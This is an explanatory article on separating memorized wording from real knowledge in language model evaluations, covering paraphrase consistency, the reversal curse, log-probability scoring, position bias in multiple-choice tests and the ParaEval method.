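# Separating memorized wording from underlying knowledge in AI model evaluations

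## What a test score says about knowledge

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict which words come next. To find out what a model knows, evaluators usually give it a list of questions, check its responses against an answer key, and report the percentage it got right. That percentage depends on both the facts the model learned in training and the wording of the test's questions and answers. Since 2019, a good deal of research has tried to separate the two effects.

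In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) asked BERT-large, a model Google released in 2018, to complete two sentences about Adriaan Pauw, a seventeenth-century Dutch statesman born in Amsterdam. It completed "Adriaan Pauw was born in" with Amsterdam, but "Adriaan Pauw is native to" with Madagascar. An evaluator who tried only one of these sentences would have no reason to suspect a problem, yet their conclusion about whether BERT-large knows where Pauw came from would depend on which sentence they tried.

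### From a question to a percentage

Most of a model's training is pretraining, in which the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. An optimization procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next a little more probable. BERT belongs to an older family of models that fill in blanks anywhere in a sentence, but the principle is the same. Nothing in pretraining marks a sentence as a fact, so any knowledge the model gains from it is a by-product of learning to predict words. After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller set of examples, often questions paired with good answers.

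A benchmark is a fixed collection of items. Each item is a question with its reference answer and any answer options. An item has both a meaning and a surface form, which is the exact wording, order and layout its author used. Some tests grade an answer that the model writes. Others don't have the model write anything and instead treat the option it assigns the highest probability as its answer.

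Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, describe what lies between the items and the percentage as a chain of five stages. They write the score of a model m as

S(m) = A(E(I(m, P(D))))

which reads from the inside out. D is the dataset of items. P is the prompt, which wraps each item in instructions and formatting. I is inference, where the model produces output under settings such as a length limit. E extracts an answer from that output and grades it, and A aggregates the grades into one number. Wording can do its damage in the item, in the prompt and in the comparison with the reference answer.

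A choice at any stage of an evaluation can change the score without any change to the model. When Berriche and colleagues audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models, they found one benchmark that cut off every answer at the first line break. Qwen3.6 produces a line break in its reasoning, before it answers, so the grader received no answer. Letting the model finish and removing the reasoning before grading raised its score by 85.9 percentage points. That was an extreme case. Changing the rule that extracts the answer moved one model's score by 79.7 points, but the median shift among the eight affected models was 1.3 points. The team also checked 998 questions because models disagreed with the answer key, and found that the key was wrong on 238 of them.

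### Scores that are too high and scores that are too low

A test score overstates a model's knowledge when the model gets items right for reasons other than knowing the answer. One such reason is memorization, in which the model answers from a stored training text and its success depends on the item resembling that text. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam: "Arguing that a lack of evidence proves something is the fallacy of", where the right option is "appeal to ignorance". A model trained on this sentence, or on a textbook definition close to it, can complete it the way a person completes a proverb. Evaluators call it contamination when the training data included the item itself or an equivalent, which may share hardly any wording with the item.

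The other reason is that questions can contain cues to their answers. LAMA, a test that Petroni and colleagues introduced in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019), turns facts from a database into sentences with a blank. In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* (2019), Jiang, Xu and colleagues calculated that a program would score 22% on LAMA's main part by always giving the most common answer for each kind of question. More than half of the answers about people's native language, for instance, are French. In other LAMA items, the names give away the answer, and BERT models scored much lower on a version without those items.

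A test can also miss knowledge that a model has. *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020) gives an example in which a model assigned the correct answer a probability of 0.04 when it read "devoted" and 0.94 when the researchers changed the word to "dedicated".

Measuring how much this matters across a whole test requires models known to have learned the same things. For *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) trained one model on a large English corpus and another on a Spanish translation of it, then gave both the same science questions, each in its own language. Scored by the probability of the answer options, the English model got 71.6% and the Spanish model 66.3%. When the models wrote their answers instead, they got 33.1% and 33.2%. If the first gap came from knowledge lost in translation, the written answers should have shown a gap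 too. Both models scored lower on the written test, which accepted only exact matches with the reference answer.

If a model has memorized some test items and misreads the wording of others, the two errors can partly cancel and produce a score that looks entirely reasonable.

### What an evaluator can set out to measure

Whether a score is too high or too low depends on what it is supposed to measure, and "knows the fact" has at least three useful meanings. It can mean that the model gives the right answer in at least one wording, that it does so in every ordinary wording, or that it can use the fact in a task rather than only state it.

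Jiang and colleagues tried to measure whether a model knows a fact in at least one wording. They argued that any single prompt gives only a lower bound on what a model knows, because the model may have learned the fact from a differently worded sentence. For example, BERT completed "DirectX is developed by" with Intel, but completed "DirectX is created by" with Microsoft, the correct answer. The team therefore collected alternative wordings, some from Wikipedia sentences and some by translating a prompt into German and back. The smaller BERT model answered 31.1% of items correctly with LAMA's handwritten prompts and 39.6% with a weighted combination of many prompts. When a fact counted as known if any prompt produced it, the score was 52.6%. Some of those additional correct answers must be luck, since a model that gets dozens of tries at questions with a few common answers will get some right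 by chance.

Elazar and colleagues went to the stricter end. Their test set, ParaRel, holds 328 sentence patterns for 38 kinds of fact, and experts checked that the patterns for each kind mean the same. The model picks from a list of candidate answers, which makes the task easier than open completion. Four of the cases they print show how far apart the two standards can lie for one model, BERT-large:

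| Fact (correct answer) | Wording A | Wording B | Wording C | Right in at least one | Right in all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birthplace of Adriaan Pauw (Amsterdam) | Amsterdam | Madagascar | Luxembourg | yes | no |
| Maker of the Nissan Livina Geniss (Nissan) | Nissan | Renault | Renault | yes | no |
| Capital of Wales (Cardiff) | Cardiff | Cardiff | Cardiff | yes | yes |
| Developer of Yahoo! Messenger (Yahoo) | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft | no | no |

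On these four facts, BERT-large scores 75% by the lenient standard and 25% by the strict one. Over the whole test, it scored 65.7% by the lenient standard, 29.5% by the strict one, and 48.1% on the single wording that LAMA had used. The Yahoo! row shows why consistency should not be treated as knowledge, since a model can give the same wrong answer to every wording.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, drew a similar line for models more recent than BERT, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They asked each question eight times and counted it as passed if more than half of the gradable answers were correct. A model *encodes* a fact if it passes at least one of two tasks that show it the original article text leading up to the fact. It *knows* the fact if it passes all four plain questions, two wordings in each of two directions. The encoding test is deliberately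 generous and would credit pure rote recall. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts, yet failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third when they had to answer immediately. When they could produce intermediate reasoning first, they still missed 11–12%.

Calderon and colleagues compared score distributions under close-to-the-source and natural phrasings in 104 statistical tests and found no significant effect of wording. The rarity of the fact and the direction of the question did reduce recall. These findings need not contradict the BERT results, because a score distribution can stay the same while many individual answers change. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested 13 models and found that paraphrasing usually changes overall accuracy only modestly but flips many individual answers between right and wrong, with mismatch rates reaching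 more than 23%. They take a right answer in at least one wording as a sign that the model has the knowledge but retrieves it unreliably. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) interprets such flips the same way, but notes that it is hard to determine directly whether a model truly knows a fact.

A model can recite a fact without being able to use it. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught small Qwen3 models invented facts, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. A recall question asks for Zorvathine's phase behavior, and a paraphrase question asks what happens to the metal below that temperature. An application question asks how to make solid Zorvathine liquid, and a composition question asks whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. Strict grading required the right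 conclusion, while lenient grading also accepted an answer that only stated the relevant fact. After training on one repeated statement of each fact, the models scored 26–28 points higher under lenient grading than under strict, because many answers stated the fact without reaching the right conclusion. Training on 24 varied examples of each fact cut the difference to 3–4 points.

Evaluators should choose among these targets based on the purpose of the test. If a customer-service model can recall a fact for only one in five wordings of a question, that knowledge is close to useless, but the same rate is high enough to matter when the worry is that somebody might extract dangerous information.

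### Why training ties facts to wording

When a model is trained on the open web, nobody can be sure whether a right answer comes from an encyclopedia article or from a near-copy of the question. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this problem by training small models only on invented text. They generated biographies of 100,000 fictional people, each with six sentences giving a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. They pretrained the models on all the biographies, fine-tuned them on questions about half of the people, and then tested them with the same kinds of questions about the other half. The models had therefore been trained on every fact the test required and on similar questions.

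When Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on one biography per person, the models memorized the text almost perfectly, predicting the first token of each attribute with over 99% accuracy, but they answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly. Many of the correct answers were birth dates, which always came right after the name. Larger models and over a thousand passes through the data did not help. Giving each person five biographies, reworded and with the sentences shuffled, raised accuracy to 96.6%. Rewording alone raised it only to 41%, so sentence order mattered as much as vocabulary.

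The researchers also used probes, which are simple classifiers that try to read a piece of information off a model's internal state. In the models trained on a single biography per person, a probe could identify the employer only about 2% of the time until just before the text named it. The model had tied the employer to the preceding sentences, so a question that gave only the person's name didn't provide enough information to recall it. In the models trained on varied biographies, the probe succeeded almost every time from early in the text, before any of the six attributes had appeared.

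Later work has softened this picture in places. Allen-Zhu and Li argued that a model that has memorized text word for word may never learn to extract the facts through fine-tuning. Wu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, had eight models memorize facts by rote with a meaningless key token, then fine-tuned them on a small set of meaningful prompts, and found that they generalized. The results may differ because Allen-Zhu and Li pretrained their models only on biographies. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, used research papers, court opinions and medical case reports instead. Paraphrases helped only when the model processed small batches of text at each update. Recasting the material as a textbook chapter, a blog post or a question-and-answer thread helped more, and the benefit grew with model size. In a setup close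 to real pretraining, a model trained on repeated copies of the originals answered 37.2% of factual multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 37.5% with nine paraphrases and 42.3% with the recast versions alone. An obscure fact may appear on the web in only one sentence, without the variety of forms that famous facts have.

Rewording a question does not test whether a model can recall the same fact in the reverse direction. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", with 30 paraphrases of each, all in the same order. The model gave the right name 96.7% of the time when given the description, but the right description only 0.1% of the time when given the name. For facts trained with the name first, the description made the correct name no more probable than a random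 one. Models easily reversed such a fact when it was in the prompt, so the failure was not one of logic. GPT-4 showed a similar gap with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not say who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son was. Berglund and colleagues did not have access to GPT-4's training data, so they could only suggest that the same mechanism was at work.

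Researchers soon found ways to reduce the reversal curse. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, greatly improved reversed recall by training models on text both forward and backward, with names kept intact. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) traces the problem to word order in training rather than a failure to understand inverse relations, and reports that training on both orders makes recall nearly equal in the two directions. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) reports breaking the curse in ordinary left-to-right models by changing only the training data.

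A milder form of the reversal problem persisted in large commercial models. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had encoded when asked in the direction of the source text and 74% when asked in reverse. The gap shrank to about 2 points when the model reasoned before answering, and reversed questions were no harder in multiple-choice form, so the model could recognize the association even when it could not produce the name. Even a model that answers in both directions may not hold one fact in the sense a person does. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) examined models whose training had removed the reversal problem and found internal evidence suggesting that they stored the forward and backward versions as separate entries.

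## Scoring answers by their probability

Log-likelihood scoring takes a model's most probable option as its answer, without having the model write anything. The method is repeatable and takes little compute, but the score depends on exactly how the test's author worded each option.

### From token probabilities to a score

Take the question "How does heat reach the handle of a metal spoon standing in hot soup?" and the option "transfer of heat by direct contact". The evaluator runs the model on the question followed by the option. The output includes the probability of "transfer" after the question, then of "of" after the question and "transfer", and so on to the end. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole option. The product is usually tiny, so evaluators add logarithms instead:

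log P(a | q) = log P(t1 | q) + log P(t2 | q, t1) + … + log P(tn | q, t1, …, tn−1)

Here q is the question, a is the option and t1 to tn are its tokens. Log-probabilities are never above zero, and the closer to zero they are, the more probable the option. Evaluators commonly turn them into one of three scores:

raw score = log P(a | q)

length-normalized score = log P(a | q) / n

PMI score = log P(a | q) − log P(a)

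Every extra token adds another negative number, so the raw score favors short options. Dividing by the length n, counted in tokens or characters, offsets this. PMI, short for pointwise mutual information, subtracts the log-probability that the option has without the question, and so measures how much the question raises it. The numbers in this example are invented:

| Option | Tokens | Raw score | Score per token | Log-probability without the question | PMI score |
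|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| transfer of heat by direct contact (right) | 6 | −13.2 | −2.2 | −17.7 | 4.5 |
| convection | 2 | −6.0 | −3.0 | −11.0 | 5.0 |
| evaporation | 2 | −7.4 | −3.7 | −10.9 | 3.5 |

Convection has the highest raw score, but it is wrong. The right answer has the highest score per token. Convection also has the highest PMI, because the question makes it about 148 times (e^5.0) more probable and the right answer only about 90 times more probable.

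No normalization is best on every test. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for such tests, compared four versions on 15 models. For all 15, the best score came from PMI on OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science, and from dividing by the number of characters on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage. Some of the differences come only from spelling. On a yes/no test, dividing by the number of characters slightly helped some models because "yes" has one more letter than "no".

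### Hiding the options or showing them

These formulas are all used in cloze scoring, in which the model gets the question and the full text of only one option at a time. In lettered scoring, the model gets the question with all the options labeled A, B, C and D, and the evaluator compares only the probabilities of the letters. Lettered scoring is closer to how people take an exam, but it requires the model to connect a letter with the text beside it, which is a separate skill.

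Small models often lack that skill, as do models early in training. Gu and colleagues tested base models, which have been through pretraining but not fine-tuning. On ARC-Challenge, a set of hard grade-school science questions, the eight weakest models scored near chance with letters but above chance with cloze scoring. OLMo-7B-0424 stayed at chance on lettered MMLU questions until it had trained on about 400 billion tokens, although its cloze scores improved well before that. Strong models do better with letters. Meta's Llama 3 70B got 93.7% on ARC-Challenge with letters and 69.0% with cloze scoring. Cloze scoring also doesn't work for options such as "none of the above", because the model isn't given the other options.

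Gu and colleagues recommend running both cloze and lettered scoring and keeping the higher score. At a minimum, an evaluator needs to report which one they used. Published ARC-Challenge scores for Llama 3 8B include both 60.2% and 78.6% because some evaluators used cloze scoring and others used lettered scoring.

The two methods also give different results for wrong answers. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk, 2025) compared models' probabilities for wrong options with how often students chose them, on 3,202 questions. For the five models tabulated, the correlation was 0.28 to 0.37 when the options' letters were scored, but only 0.13 to 0.18 when their text was scored.

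Developers accept these complications mainly because scoring probabilities takes less computation than having the model write answers. Writing an answer takes one pass through the model per token, while cloze scoring takes one pass per option. *From Understanding to Generation* (Hangya, Küch and Gold, 2025) converted written tests into probability-scored ones, which cut evaluation time by a factor of more than 35 on average. Across eight base models, the converted scores rose and fell with the written ones during training, although the two kinds of score can differ for a particular model or question. The converted scores had to take the wrong options into account, because the log-probability of the right answers to trivia questions, tracked alone, tended to fall as the models' written answers improved.

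### Preferences for letters and positions

Scoring by answer letter is also biased, because a model's score can depend on which letter marks the right answer. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023), Zheng, Zhou and colleagues moved every right answer in MMLU to the same letter. LLaMA 30B scored 53.1% with the answers in their original places, 68.2% when the right answer was always A, and 41.2% when it was always D.

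A model might favor an option because it is labeled A or because it comes first. To separate these causes, Zheng and colleagues ran one test with the letters shuffled, so that the first option might be labeled C, and another with the letters removed. GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy varied across the four letters with a standard deviation of 5.5 points in the normal layout, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 with none. The letters were therefore the main cause of this model's bias, though some other models still favored certain positions. Removing the letters usually lowered accuracy, because the researchers then had to score most of the models by the probability of the option text.

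The bias is smaller in newer and larger models but hasn't gone away. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment but scored the letters that models wrote instead of the letters' probabilities. Accuracy on MMLU differed between the best and worst position by 15.3 points for Qwen3-1.7B, 8.1 for DeepSeek-V4 and 3.6 for GPT-5.2. Putting five solved examples in the prompt raised the smallest model's difference to 56.9 points. Asking for step-by-step reasoning, which had barely reduced the bias for GPT-3.5 Turbo, reduced it for most models. Even with reasoning, GPT-5.2 showed a difference of 20.8 points on questions in Chinese.

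A small measured position bias may only mean that the test is too easy, because a model that gets nearly everything right has few uncertain answers for the bias to change. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) reports that Tamba tried every order of the options on four commercial models and could detect position bias only where accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%.

Solved examples can also reveal the answer. Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, wrote 1,000 questions out of random words, with random words as options and a randomly chosen "right" answer, so guessing would score about 25%. Some models scored over 95% when the researchers put the right answer in the same position in the examples and the test questions, which let a model succeed by repeating the letter from the examples. When the researchers replaced the letters with dashes and had models write out the full option, several models'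 scores fell close to 25%. A simpler precaution is to balance the answer letters among the examples, as the OLMES standard does.

Evaluators can also correct for the bias afterwards. Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, rotated the options of each question through every position and showed that the overall unevenness in a model's letter choices is the product of two quantities:

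unevenness = flip rate × positional skew

The flip rate is the share of questions on which the model's chosen option changes when the options are reordered. The positional skew measures how unevenly its answers to those questions are spread across the answer letters. A model that flips on 40% of questions with a skew of 0.05 has an overall unevenness of 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.02, the same as a model that flips on 10% with a skew of 0.20.

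Zheng and colleagues proposed a remedy that estimates a model's preference for each letter on a small sample of questions and divides it out. Ok and colleagues found that, across 41 open models, this mainly reduced the skew and left almost all the flips. Another remedy, combining each order of the options with its reverse, removed about a third of the flips. Part of that improvement came from questions where the model settled on the same wrong option every time, so stable answers still need to be checked against the key.

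### Synonyms that compete for probability

Cloze scoring avoids the letters but can penalize a correct option for its wording. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a person who wants to submerge himself in water and must choose between a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. A model may put most of its probability on "bathtub", which is a good answer but not one of the options. Because probabilities add up to 1, this leaves less for "whirlpool bath", and "puddle" can win. Similarly, GPT-3 correctly preferred "USA" to "Canada" as the most populous country in North America, but preferred "Canada" to "U.S. of A."

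Holtzman and colleagues proposed a form of PMI as the solution. To get an answer's log-probability without the question, they measured it after a short phrase typical of the task, such as "because" for questions about causes. On OpenBookQA, the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy was 33.2% with raw scores, 43.8% with length-normalized scores and 58.0% with PMI.

They tested their explanation by reversing the questions. When completing "The bar closed because", GPT-3 gave "it was crowded" a higher probability than "it was 3 AM". In the reversed version, the model scores the same words, "the bar closed", after each possible cause, so the causes no longer compete for probability, and GPT-3 chose 3 AM. Results over the whole set of questions were mixed. Reversal raised a GPT-2 model's raw score from 69.0% to 73.0% but lowered the largest GPT-3 model's from 85.2% to 83.6%, perhaps because some reversed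 sentences read less naturally.

PMI also did worse on some tests. On HellaSwag, the largest GPT-3 scored 77.2% with length normalization and 53.5% with PMI. Holtzman and colleagues point out that a program wrote HellaSwag's wrong endings, which tend to be on topic but odd in themselves. A model can reject these endings because they are improbable in any context, and PMI removes that information.

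Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) showed in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* that competition between wordings of the same answer can't change a model's choice if the probability outside the options is smaller than the gap between the top two options. Suppose a model gives "whirlpool bath" a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35, leaving 0.10 for all other strings. Even if every other string were a synonym for "puddle", the total for "puddle" would reach only 0.45, and the model would still choose "whirlpool bath".

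A simple fix to try is showing the model the options so that it puts more probability on them. The researchers found that this raised the probability on the options but did not always improve accuracy. On MMLU, the correlation between probability on the options and accuracy was close to +1 for two fine-tuned models, FLAN-T5 and text-davinci-003, but −0.84 for two base models, GPT-3 curie and OPT 30B. The list of options shows which strings are allowed, but a model needs the question to identify the right one. Adding the question raised the total probability on the options by only about 3 points on average, but accuracy by about 12.

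Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore advise hiding the options from base models and correcting the scores with PMI or a similar method. For fine-tuned models, they advise showing lettered options and applying no correction. They also note that, as a side effect, PMI lowers the scores of answers that fit many questions, because those answers are probable even without the question.

### Two models with the same training material

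All these corrections aim to recover what a model knows, but nobody can check whether they succeed on an ordinary model. Janeiro and colleagues built their English and Spanish models to make that check possible, training them on the same web text in the two languages. They built a pair at each of three sizes, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters per model. Each language had its own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, and both averaged about five characters per token. Otherwise the Spanish text would have been split into more tokens, and every Spanish option would have had a lower raw score. The researchers also trained a 1-billion-parameter model on English text that had been translated into Spanish and back, which changes the wording but not the language.

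The 1B English model's lead on science questions came from ARC-Easy, the easier companion to ARC-Challenge, and disappeared when the models wrote their answers. The lead was 5.3 points under raw scoring. Normalizing by characters widened it to 5.9 points and normalizing by tokens widened it to 8.0, while PMI narrowed it only to 4.4.

Comparing the raw scores with the written answers overstates the effect of the options' wording, because the prompts differed too. The 5.3-point gap came from a test with no solved examples and with English labels ("Question:", "Answer:") around the Spanish text. The gap was 4.0 points with Spanish labels, and 1.8 with five solved examples in each model's own language, as in the written test. Changing the prompts therefore removed about two-thirds of the gap while the options' wording stayed the same.

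### Rewording one side only

Janeiro and colleagues next replaced each right answer with whichever paraphrase the model found most probable, and left the wrong options alone. They write in the introduction that this raises accuracy by 5 to 8 points, but in the body of the paper they give gains of about 8, 14 and 14 points on ARC-Easy for the three model sizes. In the detailed results, both 14-point gains come from ARC-Challenge, where the English models rose from 46.9% to 61.3% at 3B and from 54.4% to 68.2% at 8B. The range of 5 to 8 fits the English models' gains on ARC-Easy at 1B (7.6 points) and on HellaSwag (just under 6). The 1B English model's gain on MMLU, from 33.3% to 62.5%, was larger than any of these. Rewording only the wrong options lowered accuracy by about 12 to 13 points on the ARC tests and by 6 to 10 on HellaSwag.

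The researchers conclude that many apparent errors are mismatches of phrasing and that the model has the knowledge. The experiment can't show that by itself, because it gives the right answer more chances to score highest. With the original and five paraphrases, the right answer has six wordings, while each of the three wrong options has one. If a model had no relevant knowledge and each of the nine strings were equally likely to score highest, the right answer would do so six times in nine, or 67%. The MMLU result is slightly below that. The experiment does show that a change of wording is enough to change many verdicts.

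### Scoring each option by its best paraphrase

ParaEval, the method that the team proposes, gives every option the same number of chances. Claude Opus 4.6 writes five paraphrases of each option, some short and some long. A filter removes duplicates and any paraphrase that matches a different option. The model under test then scores all the wordings, and each option keeps its highest score:

score of option i = the maximum of log P(wording | q) over all wordings of option i

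With invented log-probabilities and two paraphrases per option, the spoon question now comes out differently:

| Option | Original wording | Paraphrase | Paraphrase | Best | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| transfer of heat by direct contact (right) | −13.2 | "conduction" −3.1 | "direct contact" −8.3 | −3.1 | −8.2 |
| convection | −6.0 | "convection currents" −7.1 | "by convection" −4.9 | −4.9 | −6.0 |
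| evaporation | −7.4 | "by evaporation" −6.6 | "the liquid evaporating" −10.9 | −6.6 | −8.3 |

With the original wording, "convection" scores 7.2 higher than the right answer. With the best wording, the right answer scores 1.8 higher than "convection", because the model had put its probability on the word "conduction", which was not among the options.

In the real experiment, ParaEval reduced the English lead at every size. These are the gaps in percentage points under raw scoring with five solved examples, before and after:

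| Test | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 2.3 → 0.3 | 0.3 → 0.0 | 0.1 → 0.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1.1 → 0.0 | 1.9 → 0.5 | 0.8 → 0.5 |
| HellaSwag | 0.8 → −0.2 | 1.3 → 0.3 | 1.6 → 0.5 |
| MMLU | 2.7 → 0.5 | 3.8 → 0.5 | 3.4 → 0.4 |

The MMLU row is the most convincing because the gaps there were large at all three model sizes. Several of the other rows had small gaps to begin with. The 1B figures are averages over three random seeds, and on ARC-Challenge the English model's score varied between seeds by about as much as the gap.

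The method can lower a model's score. On ARC-Easy, 102 of the 1B English model's answers changed from wrong to right and 149 from right to wrong, for a net loss of about 2 points. The Spanish model's changes nearly balanced, at 126 and 124. In one English item, "parasite-host" scored below "mutualism" until it could appear as "parasitism". In another, the right answer, "They slow down", had scored above "They speed up", but "Their speed increases" scored narrowly above "Their speed decreases", so the right answer had apparently scored higher only because of its phrasing.

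The result depends on the scoring rule. With character normalization, ParaEval cut the 1B gap on ARC-Easy from 4.3 points to 2.5. Gaps also remained in four open models with 70 to 120 billion parameters. For example, Llama 3.1 70B's lead in English over Spanish on ARC-Challenge fell from 7.3 points to 6.3. These models were not trained on matched English and Spanish data, so much of the remaining gap may be a real difference in knowledge.

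### Whether translation preserved the knowledge

The argument depends on the assumption that the English and Spanish models learned the same facts, so any measured gap must be measurement error. If the translation lost facts, the true gap would be above zero, and a method that measured no gap would be missing a real difference.

Three language models graded 500 of the translated documents, giving them an average of 4.5 out of 5 for meaning and 4.4 for completeness, and flagged some text as cut short. The filter for bad translations discarded a long document only if its translation was less than a fifth of the original's length, so a translation that had lost half its content could stay in.

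Tests in which models write their own answers offer a check that doesn't depend on the answer options. On Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google, the 1B models scored 9.2% and 9.1% once the answer key included more wordings. With the same change to the key, the English models still led on the trivia test TriviaQA by 4.4 points at 1B and 6.6 at 3B. When language models judged the answers instead, every TriviaQA gap fell below 2 points. The models' knowledge seems close to equal, but probably not close enough to tell whether a remaining half-point gap is an error or a real difference in knowledge.

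### What a paraphrase can add or remove

A paraphrase can make an option easier to pick without changing its meaning. In one ARC-Easy question on identifying minerals, the right answer, "Drag an edge of the mineral across a tile", has a log-probability of −28.9. The winning paraphrase, "Streak test", has −10.6. A model that has often met this procedure's name near "mineral" can choose it without knowing what the test involves. A model can choose "Conduction" in the spoon example the same way. Another paraphrase changed "Talc is softer than diamonds" to "Diamond is harder than talc", which states the same fact but begins with the mineral famous for its hardness.

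ParaEval's procedure also slightly favors the right answer. Before paraphrasing, Claude answers the question in its own words, and if the answer is correct, the researchers add it to the right option's wordings. The wrong options get no wording written as a reply to the question. This probably affects the absolute scores more than the gap between languages, since both get the same treatment.

The researchers, who were fluent in English and Spanish, reviewed 20 paraphrases in each language and accepted 19 of the English ones and all 20 Spanish ones. They judged whether each paraphrase kept its meaning and still answered the question, but not whether it had become easier to guess. In a stricter check, reviewers would also flag any paraphrase that introduces a technical term or a word from the question.

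Paraphrasing went wrong in another way on HellaSwag. The 1B model trained on ordinary English led the one trained on back-translated English by 4.4 points, but trailed it by 1.3 under ParaEval. Its score fell from 44.5% to 41.5%, while the other model's rose from 40.1% to 42.7%. Janeiro and colleagues count this as removing the gap and don't explain why the lead reversed.

One likely reason is that the original endings suited the model trained on the original web text, while Claude's machine-written paraphrases may better suit a model trained on machine-translated text. Which model led depended on the paraphraser. The back-translated model led by 0.8 points when GPT-5 wrote the paraphrases, and the ordinary model led by 0.6 points when Gemini 3.5 Pro wrote them. The test itself may also contribute. If HellaSwag's wrong endings are wrong partly because they are awkward, as Holtzman and colleagues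 suggest, a fluent paraphrase removes the fault the model was supposed to detect. That would explain why the ordinary English models lost about 3 points on HellaSwag at every size.

### The best wording and the average wording

In the spoon example, averaging the three wordings would have kept convection ranked first, because one high-probability wording can't offset two low-probability ones. The average measures whether the model gives an answer high probability across phrasings. The maximum measures whether at least one phrasing gets high probability, which matches the lenient standard of knowing a fact in some wording.

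In Janeiro and colleagues' experiment, averaging made the gaps on the ARC tests larger than they were without paraphrases: 4.8 points at 1B, 6.0 at 3B and 4.1 at 8B. The team also added up the probabilities of all the wordings of each option, the most direct way to address competition between synonyms. This left gaps of 0.6, 1.4 and 1.1 points, compared with 0.3, 0.5 and 0.5 for the maximum.

The maximum suits an evaluator who wants to know whether a fact is in the model at all. It is a poor guide to how dependably the model will produce that fact, because a model that recognizes only the word "conduction" gets the same score as one that recognizes every description of conduction.

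## Multiple choice compared with written answers

If an evaluator removes the answer options, their wording can no longer affect the result. The model sees only the question and writes an answer, so it can't eliminate options or guess among them. But a person or program then has to judge whether the answer is correct, and that judgment can be wrong.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues argue in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) that removing the options changes the task. A written answer is right if it matches any correct answer, and there may be many of these, worded in many ways. A multiple-choice item lists one correct answer and a few wrong ones, and the model only has to tell them apart. In one of their examples, DeepSeek v3 picked the right option on a question from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per item, but gave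 a wrong answer when it saw the question without the options.

In generative scoring, the model writes text and a grader judges it. Many tests scored this way still show the model the answer options and have it write down its choice, often after some reasoning. The model can therefore still use any clues in the options, and the grader also has to find the choice in the text.

### Answering without the question

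The choice-only test measures how much the options reveal about the correct answer. *Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024) describes a version that needs no training. The evaluator takes the ordinary prompt, which contains several solved examples, and deletes the questions from both the examples and the test item, leaving only the lettered options and the examples' answers. The evaluator then compares the model's accuracy with the accuracy of always choosing the most common correct letter. If the model's response isn't one of the letters, it gets 0.25 points, the expected score for a random guess among four options, because the unusual prompt probably caused the invalid response.

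Four open models beat this baseline in 11 of 12 cases on ARC-Challenge, MMLU and HellaSwag. The largest gain was 33 points on HellaSwag, where Llama 2 70B chose the right ending 58.5% of the time without seeing the passage that came before it.

One of the three explanations Balepur and colleagues tested was that the models had memorized the answer letters. The researchers kept the question but made all four options identical, left them blank, or removed them, so that only a model that had memorized the letter could do well. The models beat the baseline only once, and by a small margin. This check catches only exact memorization, so it would miss a model that had trained on the items with their options in a different order.

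Another explanation was that individual options look right or wrong on their own, as options containing "not" might. To test this, the model was shown one option at a time and labeled it true or false. If it labeled k options true, including the right one, it scored 1/k, the expected score from guessing among them. It scored 0 if it accepted only wrong options and 0.25 if it rejected all four. On ARC-Challenge and MMLU, models scored lower this way than when they saw the four options together, so they were also comparing options with each other. A model might, for example, pick the only even number in a list of odd ones.

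The last explanation was that models work out the missing question. The researchers had each model guess the question and then answer its own guess. For Llama 2 on ARC-Challenge, they examined 43 items where the model answered correctly this way and its guessed question had an answer among the options. In 42% of them, the guess meant the same as the original question.

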